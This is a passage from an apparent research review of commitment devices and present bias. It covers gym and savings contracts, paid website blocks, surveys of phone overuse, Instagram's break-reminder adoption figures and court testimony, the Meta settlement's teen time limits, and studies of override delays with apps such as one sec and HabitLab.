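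Carrera and colleagues used the forecasts, the premiums and the actual visits to estimate how biased the members were. The average β was 0.55 and the average β̃ was 0.84, and members valued the later benefits of a visit at $9.66. In the model, the average member would like to go whenever avoiding the effort is worth less than $9.66 to them and expects to go whenever it is worth less than about $8.11, but goes only when it is worth less than about $5.31. Members were aware of about a third of their bias. The information raised this share from 30 to 49 per cent.

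A contract might still help people who accept it for poor reasons, and the 12-visit contract did raise attendance. To measure its effect on everyone, the researchers randomly gave some members the same incentive whether or not they had wanted the contract. The incentive added 3.5 visits among members who had wanted the contract and 4.0 among those who had not, so its effect was not larger for the people who chose the contract.

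In the 2020 revision of their paper, Carrera and colleagues estimate that accepting a contract left members worse off by an average of $7.91 for 8 visits, $18.69 for 12 and $10.51 for 16. The main reason is the money members forfeited when they missed the target. About 35 per cent of those who accepted the 12-visit contract lost $80 this way, an average of $28 per person who signed. To offset that, each of the 3.5 extra visits would have had to be worth $8 more than the effort it took, which is most of the $9.66 a visit brings before effort is subtracted. Present-biased members also tended to put off going at the start of the month and then go too often at the end to save their money.

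The money that members forfeited could benefit somebody else, so society as a whole may gain slightly from the contracts. According to the model, a plain subsidy for each visit would achieve the same attendance much more efficiently. Carrera and colleagues likewise conclude in the abstract of the published version (2021) that the contracts make the people offered them worse off overall and are less efficient than a subsidy.

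In 2024, Brodeur reanalysed Carrera and colleagues' data and confirmed all their main results. This makes a mistake in the calculations unlikely, but doesn't show whether other gym members would make the same choices.

*Put a bet on it* (2024) reports a new experiment with 1,629 gym members in Stockholm. Offering people a contract with their own money at stake raised their visits by 21 per cent, while offering one without money raised them by 8 per cent. The effects were largest among people who had exercised least beforehand, which is a better sign that commitment contracts reach those who need them. But the effects did not depend on how much self-control people said they had, and someone can exercise little because they don't want to exercise more, rather than because they lack self-control.

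### Savers who chose penalties that were too small

Unlike the gym members, the people John studied could choose how much money to put at stake. Working with a bank in the Philippines, she surveyed 913 people in low-income areas and offered a random half of them a savings account with regular instalments. Customers chose their own goal, schedule and penalty for missing payments, and agreed that the penalty would go to charity.

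Of the people offered the account, 27 per cent opened one. By their goal date, everyone offered it, including those who declined, had saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more at the bank, after penalties, than people who weren't offered it. But most customers who opened an account either completed their plan or stopped paying right after the opening deposit. Fifty-five per cent defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults happened immediately, so few of those customers had gained much from saving first.

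Bad luck doesn't explain this well. Illness and lost work would have interrupted plans at every stage, but these customers mostly failed at the start or not at all. John suggests that they had chosen penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

Her measure of awareness, which combined inconsistent choices over time with people's own reports of being tempted, supports this explanation. Among equally inconsistent people, the more aware were less likely to open an account, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less. Present bias on its own predicted who defaulted but not who opened an account. The researchers later let customers order the account for a second round, and the customers' answers also suggested that many had signed up by mistake the first time.

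The account came with a visit from the bank's marketers, so persuasion may have contributed to these mistakes. But failure is also common in other experiments. John cites one in which smokers deposited money they would lose if they did not quit, and 66 per cent of those who signed up failed the nicotine test. In another, 62 savers locked up their money until they reached a target sum, and only six reached it within a year.

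These customers undercommitted, meaning they chose less restriction than they needed. At sign-up, someone who undercommits looks just like someone who chooses well.

### Paying to avoid YouTube

When a commitment is in force, it is hard to tell whether the person needed it. Someone who blocks a website and gets a lot done might have worked just as hard without the block. Ek and Samahita (2022) dealt with this in *Pessimism and Overcommitment* by letting people pay for a restriction and then withholding it from most of them.

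Their American participants worked online for 15 minutes, copying blurry Greek letters for 50 cents per correct row. The researchers then told them to expect a second round with YouTube videos from categories they liked. Before each row, one video would start playing in a pop-up window, and then that video and nine others would appear below the work. Participants could offer up to $1 to have the videos removed. A higher offer raised the chance of removal, but never above one half, and 94 per cent of participants ended up with the videos. The researchers could therefore compare the offers with how much the videos actually cost participants.

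About 40 per cent offered something for the restriction. Most people then resisted the videos. Judged by lost earnings alone, 19 per cent of those who faced the videos had overcommitted, meaning they had offered more than the restriction would have been worth, and 48 per cent had undercommitted by offering too little. Some people find it tiring to ignore a video even if they never click on it. Ek and Samahita also asked how tempting people expected the videos to be and whether resisting was harder than expected. With these answers included, 17 per cent had overcommitted and 24 per cent had undercommitted.

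Overcommitment was therefore common, since roughly two in five of the people who offered money for the restriction seem to have offered too much. They had expected the videos to slow them down more than other people did, but the videos slowed them down less. Some overcommitment is unavoidable. A person who thinks they have an even chance of giving in may sensibly pay for protection and then find that they did not need it, just as most people who insure their homes never have a fire.

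Added up over all participants, the losses from undercommitment were nearly five times those from overcommitment. To calculate this ratio, Ek and Samahita put a dollar value on each person's error, counting only money and assuming that resisting temptation is not unpleasant in itself.

If resisting is tiring, the true ratio is even higher. People who refused to pay and then struggled to ignore the videos lost more than just earnings, while those who offered money would have avoided some strain and so overpaid by less. But the calculation also ignores any pleasure people got from the videos, and counting it would lower the ratio. Someone who watched one during a dull task and earned $2 less may have found it worth the money.

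The limits on the offers also affect the comparison, because nobody could overpay by more than $1, while a participant who refused to pay and completed five fewer rows lost $2.50. With a more expensive restriction or less valuable work, overcommitment could have cost relatively more. The ratio is good evidence that failing to buy a restriction can be the more expensive mistake, but its value of five is specific to this task.

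### Fines, blocks and phone limits

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether self-aware people want commitment, partly because the commitments worked differently. The Berkeley participants chose to make their earlier plan more likely to count, and faced no penalty if they later wanted to change it. The gym members and the savers chose a penalty for failing, and could still fail. People who know they are likely to lapse have good reason to want the first kind of commitment and to avoid the second, unless the penalty is large enough to keep them from lapsing.

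The effects of information fit this explanation. Learning about their own overoptimism made gym members less interested in contracts with a penalty. But the students who saw a record of how much work they had put off became willing to do more extra tasks to get a commitment that, like the Berkeley one, made their earlier plan more likely to count.

The workers Kaur and colleagues studied are an exception, because their contracts carried a penalty but still helped those who seemed to need them most. The workers could choose a new target every day, and John notes that the stakes were large and the workers set cautious targets. Experience may have taught them what they could achieve.

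A hard phone limit resembles the Berkeley commitment because it holds users to their earlier plan even if they later change their minds. A soft limit is more like a contract with a penalty, but the penalty is only a few taps. If users became more aware of their present bias, some might therefore give up soft limits as useless, while others might switch to hard ones. The total number of limits could rise or fall.

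The losses at the gym do not carry over directly to phones. They came mostly from forfeited money, and a user who dismisses a phone limit forfeits nothing. A daily limit also rules out the rush at the end of the month. Carrera and colleagues say that their results need not hold for other behavior or other types of contracts. An app limit that is too strict is usually a small nuisance, because the user can loosen it the next day.

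But a free limit is weaker evidence about the person who sets it, because setting one by mistake does little harm. At Berkeley, the share of participants who chose commitment fell from 59 to 9 per cent when its price rose from nothing to 25 cents. Demand for phone limits held up better. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, 58 per cent of users would have given up some money to keep theirs, though they had more to gain from three weeks of limits than the Berkeley participants had from rescheduling a few minutes of work.

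As Allcott and colleagues argued, repeated use of phone limits is more informative than a single decision about a gym contract. The most informative cases are users who tighten a limit after using it.

The methods used by Carrera and colleagues and by Ek and Samahita would also work for phones. Researchers could offer users one payment for staying below a certain screen time and another for exceeding it, and count how many accept both. They could also ask all users to set limits, then switch the limits on for only some of them. The other users' screen time would show how far people exceed their chosen limits when nothing stops them.

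## What users say they want and how many switch limits on

Outside experiments, the evidence about phone users comes from surveys and from technology companies' counts of who uses their tools. These sources seem to conflict. About half of American adults say they spend too much time on their phones, but according to an internal Instagram document, under 2 per cent of teenagers used the app's break reminder.

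### What people tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *About half of Americans say they spend too much time* (2026) reports a survey of 9,750 US adults from Pew's regular panel. Pew surveyed them between 26 May and 1 June 2026 and weighted the answers to represent the adult population. Of those surveyed, 53 per cent said they spent too much time on their smartphone, 36 per cent said the amount was about right and 3 per cent said it was too little.

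The pollsters then asked smartphone owners whether they had "ever" tried to reduce their smartphone time during the previous year. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 49 per cent of owners said yes, which is 45 per cent of all adults. It also reports that 58 per cent of adults under 50 had tried, compared with 23 per cent of those aged 65 or over. The word "ever" makes it easy to say yes, since one attempt lasting an afternoon would count.

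Pew Research Center found that 25 per cent of those who had tried to cut back thought they had been very or extremely successful, 52 per cent somewhat successful, and 23 per cent not too successful or not successful at all. So about 11 per cent of all adults had tried to cut back and felt they had clearly succeeded.

Far fewer people use an app to manage their screen time than try to reduce it. In YouGov's *For many Americans their smartphone is the last thing they see*, 36 per cent of Americans said they had intentionally tried to reduce their screen time in the past year, but only 17 per cent had ever used an app to track or limit it. Even if all the app users were among those who had tried, more than half of those trying to cut back did so without an app. The 17 per cent also includes people who only tracked their use and set no limits. About half of those who had used an app found it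 at least somewhat effective.

The polling company CivicScience found that 8 per cent of US social media users limit their daily time on social media with an app or browser extension, such as Apple's Screen Time. Another 9 per cent said they intended to.

Teenagers give similar answers to adults when asked about social media as a whole. For *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health*, Faverio, Anderson and Park (2025) of Pew surveyed 1,391 Americans aged 13 to 17, recruited through their parents, in autumn 2024. Forty-five per cent said they spent too much time on social media, and 49 per cent said the amount was about right. The share saying "too much" had been 36 per cent in 2022 and 27 per cent in 2023. Teenagers' habits are unlikely to have changed that much from year to year, so the answers probably also depend on what people were hearing about social media at the time, or on details of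 the surveys.

Asking about one app at a time produces much lower figures. In *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025. They found that 28 per cent of TikTok users said they spent too much time on the app, compared with 19 per cent of Instagram users and 19 per cent of Snapchat users. For each app, between 63 and 71 per cent of users said the time they spent was about right.

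Both sets of answers can be accurate. A teenager who spends half an hour on each of four apps may be happy with each one but unhappy about the two-hour total. If so, they have little reason to set a limit inside any single app, which is the only kind of limit the app's owner can count.

### What a stated wish is worth

People who say they use their phone too much are comparing their actual use with the use they would like. A limit appeals only to people who expect this gap to continue, and a survey question about "too much" use doesn't measure that expectation. A partially naive user who scrolled until two in the morning can tell a pollster that they use their phone too much and still expect to be in bed by eleven tonight.

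The people who tried to cut back and failed have had a chance to learn what to expect, though O'Donoghue and Rabin's smokers failed repeatedly and did not learn.

People can also say they use their phones too much without being present-biased. They may resent the hours their job or friends require, and a limit would not change those demands. They can also tell a pollster they use their phones too much without committing to use them less, or saying which hour of scrolling they would give up or what they would do without maps in the evening. Most of Castelo and colleagues' volunteers said they were motivated to use their phones less, but about a quarter complied with the block.

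Guilt and social norms may push the answers up further. In Pixel Envy's *About Half of U.S. Smartphone Owners Say They Spend Too Much Time*, a commentator on the Pew survey wonders whether society now approves more of people who shame themselves for their device use, though he says the results match what he hears from friends and family. Faverio and colleagues found that 44 per cent of parents of teenage TikTok users thought their child spent too much time on the app, compared with 28 per cent of the teenagers. A teenager who has heard this complaint often enough may repeat it without wanting to change anything.

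However, teenagers don't simply repeat the standard criticism of social media. In the 2024 survey, Faverio and colleagues found that 48 per cent thought it had a mostly negative effect on people their age, but only 14 per cent thought it had a mostly negative effect on themselves. If they had all been trying to give the approved answer, more of them would presumably have said it affected them badly too.

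A better check is whether people who complain are more likely to act. In the same Pew Research Center survey, 49 per cent of teenagers who said they spent too much time on social media had cut back, compared with 41 per cent of those who were satisfied. Satisfied teenagers made up nearly half of all those who had cut back. Some were probably satisfied because cutting back had worked, but we cannot tell from a single survey. Half of the dissatisfied teenagers had not cut back at all, because their dissatisfaction was mild, they had not got round to it, or they doubted they could.

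Stated wishes can also understate demand. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, 78 per cent kept a binding limit, although few had shown much interest beforehand. A person's survey answer can overstate or understate how likely they are to use a limit when offered one.

### Instagram's break reminder

Meta's Instagram launched a tool called Take a Break in December 2021. When someone had been scrolling for a certain time, the app would prompt them to pause and suggest that they set reminders for future breaks. Teenagers would also get notifications recommending the reminders. In a company blog post, *Raising the Standard for Protecting Teens and Supporting Parents Online*, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that more than 90 per cent of the teenagers who set reminders in early tests kept them on.

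The post did not mention how many teenagers set them. A figure emerged in August 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California, where four states were accusing Meta of misleading the public about the risks of its apps. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that, according to an internal document, 1.8 per cent of teenagers used them at one point. Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed the figure.

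George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team in 2022 and early 2023, gave a much lower number. His team found that fewer than 0.165 per cent of teenage users switched the tool on and then took the break, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. A later review put the share at 0.2 per cent.

SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* also gives a figure for Quiet Mode, a 2023 feature that silences notifications late at night. The table shows what each figure measures.

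| Figure | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.8% | Teenagers who had adopted Take a Break | Michigan Public; SBS |
| Under 0.165%, later 0.2% | Teenage users who switched Take a Break on and then took a break | The Next Web |
| Over 90% | Teenagers who had set the reminders and kept them on, in early tests | Mosseri |
| 8.7% | Adoption of Quiet Mode | SBS |

The figures for Take a Break are compatible. If they describe the same period, which they may not, then out of 1,000 teenagers, about 18 would have adopted the tool, 16 or 17 of them would have kept it on, and two would have taken a break when prompted. Accounts of the trial differ on whether the 1.8 per cent had only switched the tool on or had "actually used" it.

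Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, pointed out that 0.2 per cent of Instagram's teenagers is still hundreds of thousands of people, and Volichenko agreed. He also accepted that what Meta had published was accurate, but objected that Meta's goal for the tool had not been ambitious enough.

### The default that Instagram turned down

Teenagers had to opt in to Take a Break. Volichenko testified that someone at Instagram proposed turning it on for everyone by default and letting users turn it off, but the company refused because the trade-off with its "core metrics" was not desirable. He said staff feared large drops in those metrics, which several levels of managers would have had to explain to their superiors. SBS reports similar testimony that leadership did not approve Quiet Mode as a default for younger teenagers and that the setting was hard to find in the app.

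If this testimony is right, people at Instagram must have expected many teenagers to leave the default reminder on and some to close the app, because a reminder that everyone switched off or ignored would not have reduced the company's audience. But they were predicting what teenagers would put up with, which may differ from what teenagers wanted.

Mosseri gave a more favorable account, saying the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped" and that he wished Instagram had fixed the low uptake sooner. He described Take a Break as one of many features, since problems like this have no "silver bullets". Instagram made it a default in its new Teen Accounts in late 2024, which Mosseri said made the early figures "entirely moot". The states' lawyer replied that Instagram made this change only after the states sued in 2023. Meta settled the day after this exchange, so the jury never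 gave a verdict.

### Why so few teenagers switched it on

Many teenagers probably didn't use the tool because they were content with the time they spent on Instagram. In 2025, 71 per cent of the app's teenage users told Pew that their time on it was about right, but 19 per cent said it was too much. Even if all of the 1.8 per cent who adopted the tool had come from that 19 per cent, about nine in ten of the dissatisfied teenagers would have done without it. The comparison is rough because the survey and adoption figures come from different years.

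Low adoption can result from several small obstacles in a row. Suppose 20 per cent of teenagers want to use Instagram less. Half of them know about the reminder, half of those foresee that they will go on overusing the app, and just over a third of those think a reminder would help enough to be worth setting up. Adoption is then about 1.8 per cent. It would be the same if only 2 per cent of teenagers wanted to use Instagram less and nine in ten of them set a reminder. Researchers therefore cannot tell from adoption alone whether the problem is widespread or rare.

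Some of the obstacles come from the tools' design. Francesco Fogu, who directs product design at Instagram, conceded in court that the company knew fewer people would use the tools if they were not on by default. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that Take a Break was "designed to fail" because most people never change such a setting. He compared it to an airbag that the driver has to switch on before every journey.

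If the notifications that Mosseri promised reached most teenagers, lack of awareness is a weaker explanation for low use of Take a Break than for low use of Quiet Mode. But the app made its suggestion to people who had been scrolling for a while, which is a poor time to ask present-biased users to put their long-term interests first. Allcott and colleagues instead invited people to choose their limits in a survey, away from the feed.

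Naive teenagers would have declined the reminder because they expected to stop without it. Béjar noted that users could snooze the reminder, so it was about as weak as a limit can be. Some of the most self-aware teenagers may have declined it because they knew that having to tap snooze wouldn't stop them.

The tool also didn't suit every kind of overuse. Stekloff established in cross-examination that someone who opens Instagram many times a day for a few minutes would never trigger a reminder that depends on long sessions. Others may have preferred a different limit, such as the phone's own timer, which covers every app and which Instagram's count would not include.

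The gap between Instagram's two tools suggests that design affects adoption a good deal. Nearly five times as many teenagers adopted Quiet Mode as the other tool, even though it was hard to find. Its users give up less, because they can keep scrolling and lose only the late-night interruptions. If adoption measured only how many teenagers were aware of a self-control problem, the two figures should have been closer.

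### Why most of those who set it kept it

The 90 per cent figure covers only teenagers who had already chosen the reminder, and who presumably liked the idea most. It doesn't show how many of the other 98 per cent want one.

Even for the adopters, keeping the reminder on is a weak sign that they valued it, because turning it off meant going back into the settings. A user who dismisses the reminder without reading it has little reason to do that, and the 0.2 per cent figure suggests that most adopters rarely took the breaks. The published claim also came from early tests, and Mosseri did not say in his post how long they lasted.

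High retention rules out the possibility that people tried the reminders and found them unbearable. The same retention with a firmer limit would be better evidence of demand, because users would have to give something up to keep it.

### Limits that nobody chose

Once a company switches a limit on for everybody, the number of people who have it is almost useless as a measure of demand. Mosseri told the court that use of Take a Break had "significantly improved" since the early figures, but some of that improvement must come from 2024, when the reminder became a default for teenagers who had never asked for it. TikTok's one-hour prompt for teenagers is also on by default, so the number who have it is no better as a measure.

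Meta said in 2025 that 97 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions in their Teen Accounts. These users may have approved of the restrictions, but they may also have kept them out of inertia or because anyone under 16 needs a parent's consent to turn them off.

The figures from before and after the change show how little a default setting reveals about what users want. About 2 per cent of teenagers turned the reminder on when it was off by default, and about 3 per cent turned something off when a bundle of restrictions that included the reminder was on by default. If these were the same teenagers facing the same choice, about 95 per cent would have kept whichever setting Instagram chose. Only the few who changed the setting revealed a preference, and some who wanted to change it could not because they needed parental consent.

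#### The two-hour limit in the Meta settlement

A settlement between Meta and 51 attorneys general will bring a much stricter default. The California Attorney General announced the proposed settlement on 26 August 2026, and the judge approved it the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*), though some coverage still calls it proposed. Meta will pay the states up to about $17 billion over ten years and, according to Jackson (2026) in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, admitted no wrongdoing.

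PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that users under 18 will by default get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, after which the apps lock until midnight. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the limit. The apps will also lock between midnight and 6 a.m. A teenager can choose a stricter limit alone but needs a supervising parent to approve a looser one.

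The agreement took effect on 27 August 2026. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce compulsory pauses after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and until late February 2027 to introduce the two-hour limit, which lasts for five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all become bound by equivalent rules, the limit falls to one hour per app, still with a maximum of two hours across Meta's apps, and the commitment extends to ten years.

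Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, call this a "hard limit", though a teenager can override it if a parent agrees. It isn't a commitment device, because the user did not choose it. The same is true of the 90-hour monthly limit for minors that, according to Stocktonia, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to impose in a separate case.

Teenagers' time on Instagram may fall steeply when the limit arrives, but that will not show that they wanted to use it less. Béjar told the Associated Press that teenagers may put the phone down at two hours and still be distressed, because the app's design leaves them craving more. The usage data will look the same whether a teenager is relieved to stop or stops only because they have no choice.

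Changes to the default will be more revealing. Teenagers who set themselves one hour instead of two will have chosen a stricter limit, unless a parent pressed them to. Parents who loosen the limit must choose whether the change lasts one day, a week, 30 days or indefinitely. Repeated one-day exceptions would suggest that the family accepts the limit but allows more time on evenings when it seems worthwhile, although that would reflect the parent's judgment as much as the teenager's. Adults' choices will be easier to interpret. Ortutay and Grantham-Philips report that adults will be able to adopt versions of individual controls, such as daily reminders, but not the teenagers' settings as a whole. Someone who turns 18 and sets a daily reminder will reveal more about their own wishes than they did by leaving a default alone for years.

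The agreement also includes a fairer way to measure demand, though for a different setting. Meta must let teenagers replace the personalised feed on their home screen with a chronological one from accounts they follow. It must offer them the switch soon after they join and every 90 days after that, unless they turn the reminders off, and it may not preselect or favor either answer. Teenagers therefore don't have to find the setting themselves, and inertia has much less effect on their choice. If Meta offered time limits in the same way, the share who accepted would be a far better measure of demand than 1.8 or 97 per cent.

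It would still measure demand only for the option offered. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser at New York University, told Jackson that users dislike chronological feeds and are unlikely to choose one. She would rather let them build a feed from topics and people they select. A teenager who turns down the chronological feed may therefore be unhappy with the personalised one too. Similarly, someone who declines a snoozable reminder may want a limit they can't postpone.

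## What users do when a limit is reached

Most phone limits are soft, so someone who sets one has to choose again whenever their time runs out whether to stop or override the limit. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people overrode their limits so often that use fell by much less than the limits implied.

An override contradicts the user's earlier choice, but the phone's record doesn't show which of the two choices the user would stand by.

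### Three readings of an override

An override may be a lapse. The user taps "Ignore Limit" on an ordinary evening, against their earlier plan, and may wish the next day that they had stopped.

Overriding the limit may also be a sensible response to new circumstances. If an old friend is online, the evening is worth 25 units instead of 10, and the user who set the limit would have wanted an exception.

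Or the user may have set the wrong limit. Someone who sets a limit of 30 minutes a day on a messaging app, then finds that they need 45 for work, will override it every working day without regret. John argues that people who misjudge their self-control often choose the wrong commitment, and she extends the argument to people who are overconfident about their attention or about how often something unexpected will come up. If a limit is too weak, each lapse is also evidence that the user needs a different one.

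A researcher can't tell these cases apart by the number of overrides alone. The table shows what three other kinds of evidence would look like in each.

| What the override was | If asked the next day | What the user does with the limit | If the user has to wait a few minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lapse | Regrets it | Keeps it or makes it stricter | Often gives up |
| A response to new circumstances | Is glad of it | Keeps it as it was | Usually waits and carries on |
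| A result of a badly set limit | Is glad of it, or annoyed by the limit | Changes or removes it | Waits and carries on, day after day |

None of this evidence is conclusive. People answer questions about regret when the pleasure is over and they are tired, so they may regret an evening they would choose again. They may also say what they think they ought to say. Apple's and Google's daily limits come back on their own at midnight, so a limit still in place the next day may show only that the user did nothing. Restoring a deleted limit in the settings, or tightening an existing one, is much better evidence that the user wants it.

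### Making people wait

Allcott and colleagues tested the effect of waiting in their experiment by randomly dividing the people who had limits into five groups of roughly 230. When time ran out on an app, people in one group could extend the limit immediately. Three other groups had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes after asking for more time, and the last group couldn't extend the limit at all. Everyone got warnings five minutes and one minute before an app closed, and people who asked for an extension chose its length.

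Having to wait for extra time is inconvenient, but it also changes the user's decision. In their plan for the experiment, Allcott and colleagues point out that a user who asks for time that starts later is choosing for their future self, much as they did when they set the limit. If temptation fades quickly, the user will choose roughly as they would have in advance.

In the scrolling example, suppose the wait is long enough that the evening's pleasure counts as "later" when the user decides. Then β shrinks both the pleasure and the harm. The table gives the value of an override at the moment of decision, and the user overrides whenever that value is positive.

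| User and evening | Override starts immediately | Override starts after the wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 0.6, ordinary evening | 10 − 9 = +1 | 6 − 9 = −3 |
| β = 0.6, valuable evening | 25 − 9 = +16 | 15 − 9 = +6 |
| β = 0.4, ordinary evening | 10 − 6 = +4 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| β = 0.4, valuable evening | 25 − 6 = +19 | 10 − 6 = +4 |

With the wait, both users override the limit only on valuable evenings, even the user with β = 0.4, who would put up with 2 units of effort every night to keep scrolling. To stop that user with effort alone, the limit would have to take more than 4 units to dismiss, and the user would have to spend that effort on every valuable evening too.

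In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues make the same case for a short delay and add that people may abandon a limit altogether if they can't relax it. They call the right amount of friction an open question.

The experiment should help answer that question, but the results for the different delays are not yet public. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song left them out of their 2022 article and saved them for a separate paper with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer. The June 2026 brief lists that paper, *Flexibility through Delay*, as a manuscript in preparation.

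When the results appear, the wait length at which overrides fall will matter as much as how far they fall. If a two-minute wait makes overrides much less frequent than no wait, and longer waits add little, then most temptation probably passes within two minutes and the remaining overrides are mostly deliberate. If overrides keep falling as waits increase to 20 minutes, temptation may last longer. But long waits also deter people with good reasons to override. Someone who needs to check their train's platform can't wait 20 minutes, so the delay would make an urgent need look like a passing temptation.

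A user who still wants to scroll after a five-minute wait isn't necessarily making a considered choice, because boredom or loneliness can last all evening. Some users may also ask for an extension just in case. Once the wait is over, the pleasure of scrolling is immediately available again, so a partially naive user may scroll for longer than they expected when they asked.

The groups may also have set different limits. People who found they could not extend a limit had reason to allow themselves more time, and would then reach the limit less often. Allcott and colleagues planned to compare both the strictness of limits and the overrides across the groups, and to measure the effect of each delay on total use. The last comparison is the most reliable because the delays were randomly assigned.

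More friction generally means less screen time. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper about a prototype digital wellbeing tool, cites earlier studies in which stricter tools reduced use more, and notes that users expect this. But a tool that prevented every override would also stop the useful ones, so the reduction in screen time alone can't show which delay is best for users.

### A pause before the app opens

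The app one sec already provides evidence on very short waits. Users choose which apps it covers. When they try to open one, a pop-up shows a message asking them to think about opening it, makes them wait briefly and then offers the option of not going ahead.

In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen followed 280 users for six weeks. When one sec interrupted an attempt to open an app, users closed the app 36 per cent of the time on average. By the end of the six weeks, according to one sec's own account of the study, they also tried to open the chosen apps 37 per cent less often than in the first week.

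The two effects multiply. If users make 63 attempts instead of 100 and go through with 64 per cent of them, they open the apps about 40 times, a fall of 60 per cent. TIME gives the study's overall figure as 57 per cent.

The abandoned attempts look like use that a short wait should remove, since someone who opens Instagram, waits a few seconds and changes their mind probably had no pressing reason to be there. Some of these attempts may not involve temptation in the economist's sense, because people often open an app out of habit before they have decided anything. The fall in attempts over the six weeks suggests that the habit weakened, although people might also have learned that opening the app would be a nuisance.

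The remaining 64 per cent are harder to classify, because they include both messages that users needed to answer and temptations that lasted more than a few seconds.

Grüning and colleagues tested the parts of the pop-up separately in an online experiment with 500 people who were watching short videos. The option to decline a video reduced viewing the most. The delay also reduced viewing, but the message did not. Asking people whether they want to go on may therefore matter more than giving temptation time to fade.

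The field results come from people who had chosen to install one sec and had picked the apps they wanted help with. They knew they had a problem and wanted to deal with it, so the same pause would probably do less for an average phone user. Many may have installed one sec when their phone use was unusually high, in which case some of the later fall would have happened anyway. The study measured the fall in attempts against the users' own first week, when one sec was already interrupting them, so it doesn't show how a similar group without the app would have behaved. Riedel, one of the three researchers, is the app's maker.

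A trial of another app, Wellspent, did have a control group. The app is closer to an ordinary time limit, because users set a limit for the social media apps that cause them most trouble and see a full-screen message, which they can ignore, when they reach it. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports that people randomly assigned to Wellspent spent less time on their most problematic apps and had fewer problems with their smartphone use in general. Their problems with social media apps in particular and their confidence in their self-control did not improve significantly. So a limit that people can override may reduce use without making them feel more in control.

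### "No intervention now, but ask me again"

Studies that last only a few weeks can miss what happens when people repeatedly override a limit. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) examined this with HabitLab, a browser extension that intervenes when users visit websites they have chosen to spend less time on. An easy intervention might display a timer, a medium one might hide the news feed until the user asks for it, and a hard one might close the tab after a countdown.

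Harder interventions shortened Facebook visits more. In a randomized test, the median visit lasted 199 seconds with no intervention, 185 with an easy one, 161 with a medium one and 135 with a hard one.

When they installed HabitLab, 8,372 users said how hard they wanted the interventions to be. "Easy" was the most popular answer and "no intervention" the least. HabitLab later repeated the question when they visited the sites they had named. Kovacs and colleagues tracked the 1,240 users who answered at least 200 times. Many tried different levels at first but gradually moved to easier ones, and by the 200th choice 73 per cent were choosing no intervention at all.

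These users could have uninstalled the extension or chosen to be left alone. In a further study, after the question about difficulty, HabitLab also asked users whether it should ask again on the next visit or after an hour, a day or a week. The 644 users made about 32,000 choices over 385 days. Their most common combination was no intervention on the current visit and another question on the next. They didn't tire of being asked, either. Among the 349 users who made at least ten choices, the share who wanted to be asked on the next visit rose slightly at first and then stayed about the same.

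Kovacs and colleagues found that once users had settled into choosing no intervention, they only occasionally chose anything else. In a simulation covering all difficulty levels, a system that asked users at most once a week and otherwise assumed they would repeat their last answer was right 92.8 per cent of the time.

#### How this matches partial naivety

People who install HabitLab evidently expect some trouble controlling themselves. But they also seem to overestimate how much self-control they will have on the next visit, as partially naive people do.

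The partially naive user in the scrolling example (β = 0.6, β̃ = 0.8) would behave the same way. They decline the intervention now but expect to accept it next time, so they ask HabitLab to offer it again, and on the next visit they decline again. A sophisticated user would foresee this and have little reason to ask for another offer.

Visits vary in how tempting they are. A partially naive user may expect to give in on the most tempting visits, which is why they installed the extension, but not expect to give in on the others.

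HabitLab's question also came at a bad time for such a user, just as they arrived at the site. Kovacs and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how hard they want future interventions to be. Allcott and colleagues' app worked this way, and most of its users kept their limits to the end. The two groups also differed in other ways, including the payments and encouragement they received from researchers, so timing may explain only part of the contrast.

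#### Other explanations

Users may have lost interest. Kovacs and colleagues note that someone might install HabitLab to get through a deadline and care less about distractions afterwards, or might find that an intervention stops working and becomes an annoyance. Choosing no intervention would then be a sensible response to new circumstances. This doesn't easily explain why people kept asking to be shown the question, though, since someone who no longer wanted help could have postponed it for a week.

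Kovacs and colleagues think that users may be protecting their self-image. Like a dieter who promises that this dessert is the last, they can enjoy the lapse without admitting that they have given up. Or they may value the question as a reminder. If so, the reminder was ineffective, because visits were no shorter when the question appeared.

The optimism that Breig and colleagues described could also explain this behavior. A user who always expects tomorrow to be easier would keep choosing to be asked again later, even without present bias.

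Another, simpler possibility is that users want to be asked because answering takes so little time. The median user took 1.55 seconds to answer. A hard intervention shortened the median Facebook visit by 64 seconds, so a user who cares about the time saved would save time overall by accepting one on about one visit in 41. A sophisticated user who expected to refuse almost every time could still reasonably want to be asked. The request to be asked is therefore weaker evidence of naivety than it first appears. It would be stronger evidence if users had to give something up to keep being asked, or if HabitLab had asked them to predict their next answer.

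Many HabitLab users complained that there were too many questions. In an experiment with 1,108 people, those who saw the question on a quarter of visits left HabitLab at a 22 per cent lower rate than those who saw it on every visit. People who ask for a reminder on every visit may therefore misjudge both how they will respond to it and how much they will come to dislike it.

The 73 per cent figure describes people who used HabitLab long enough to make 200 choices. It leaves out anyone who had uninstalled the extension by then. Presumably some of those people had given up and others had succeeded. HabitLab's users had also found the extension themselves, and 81 per cent were men.

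### When people restore a limit they have dropped

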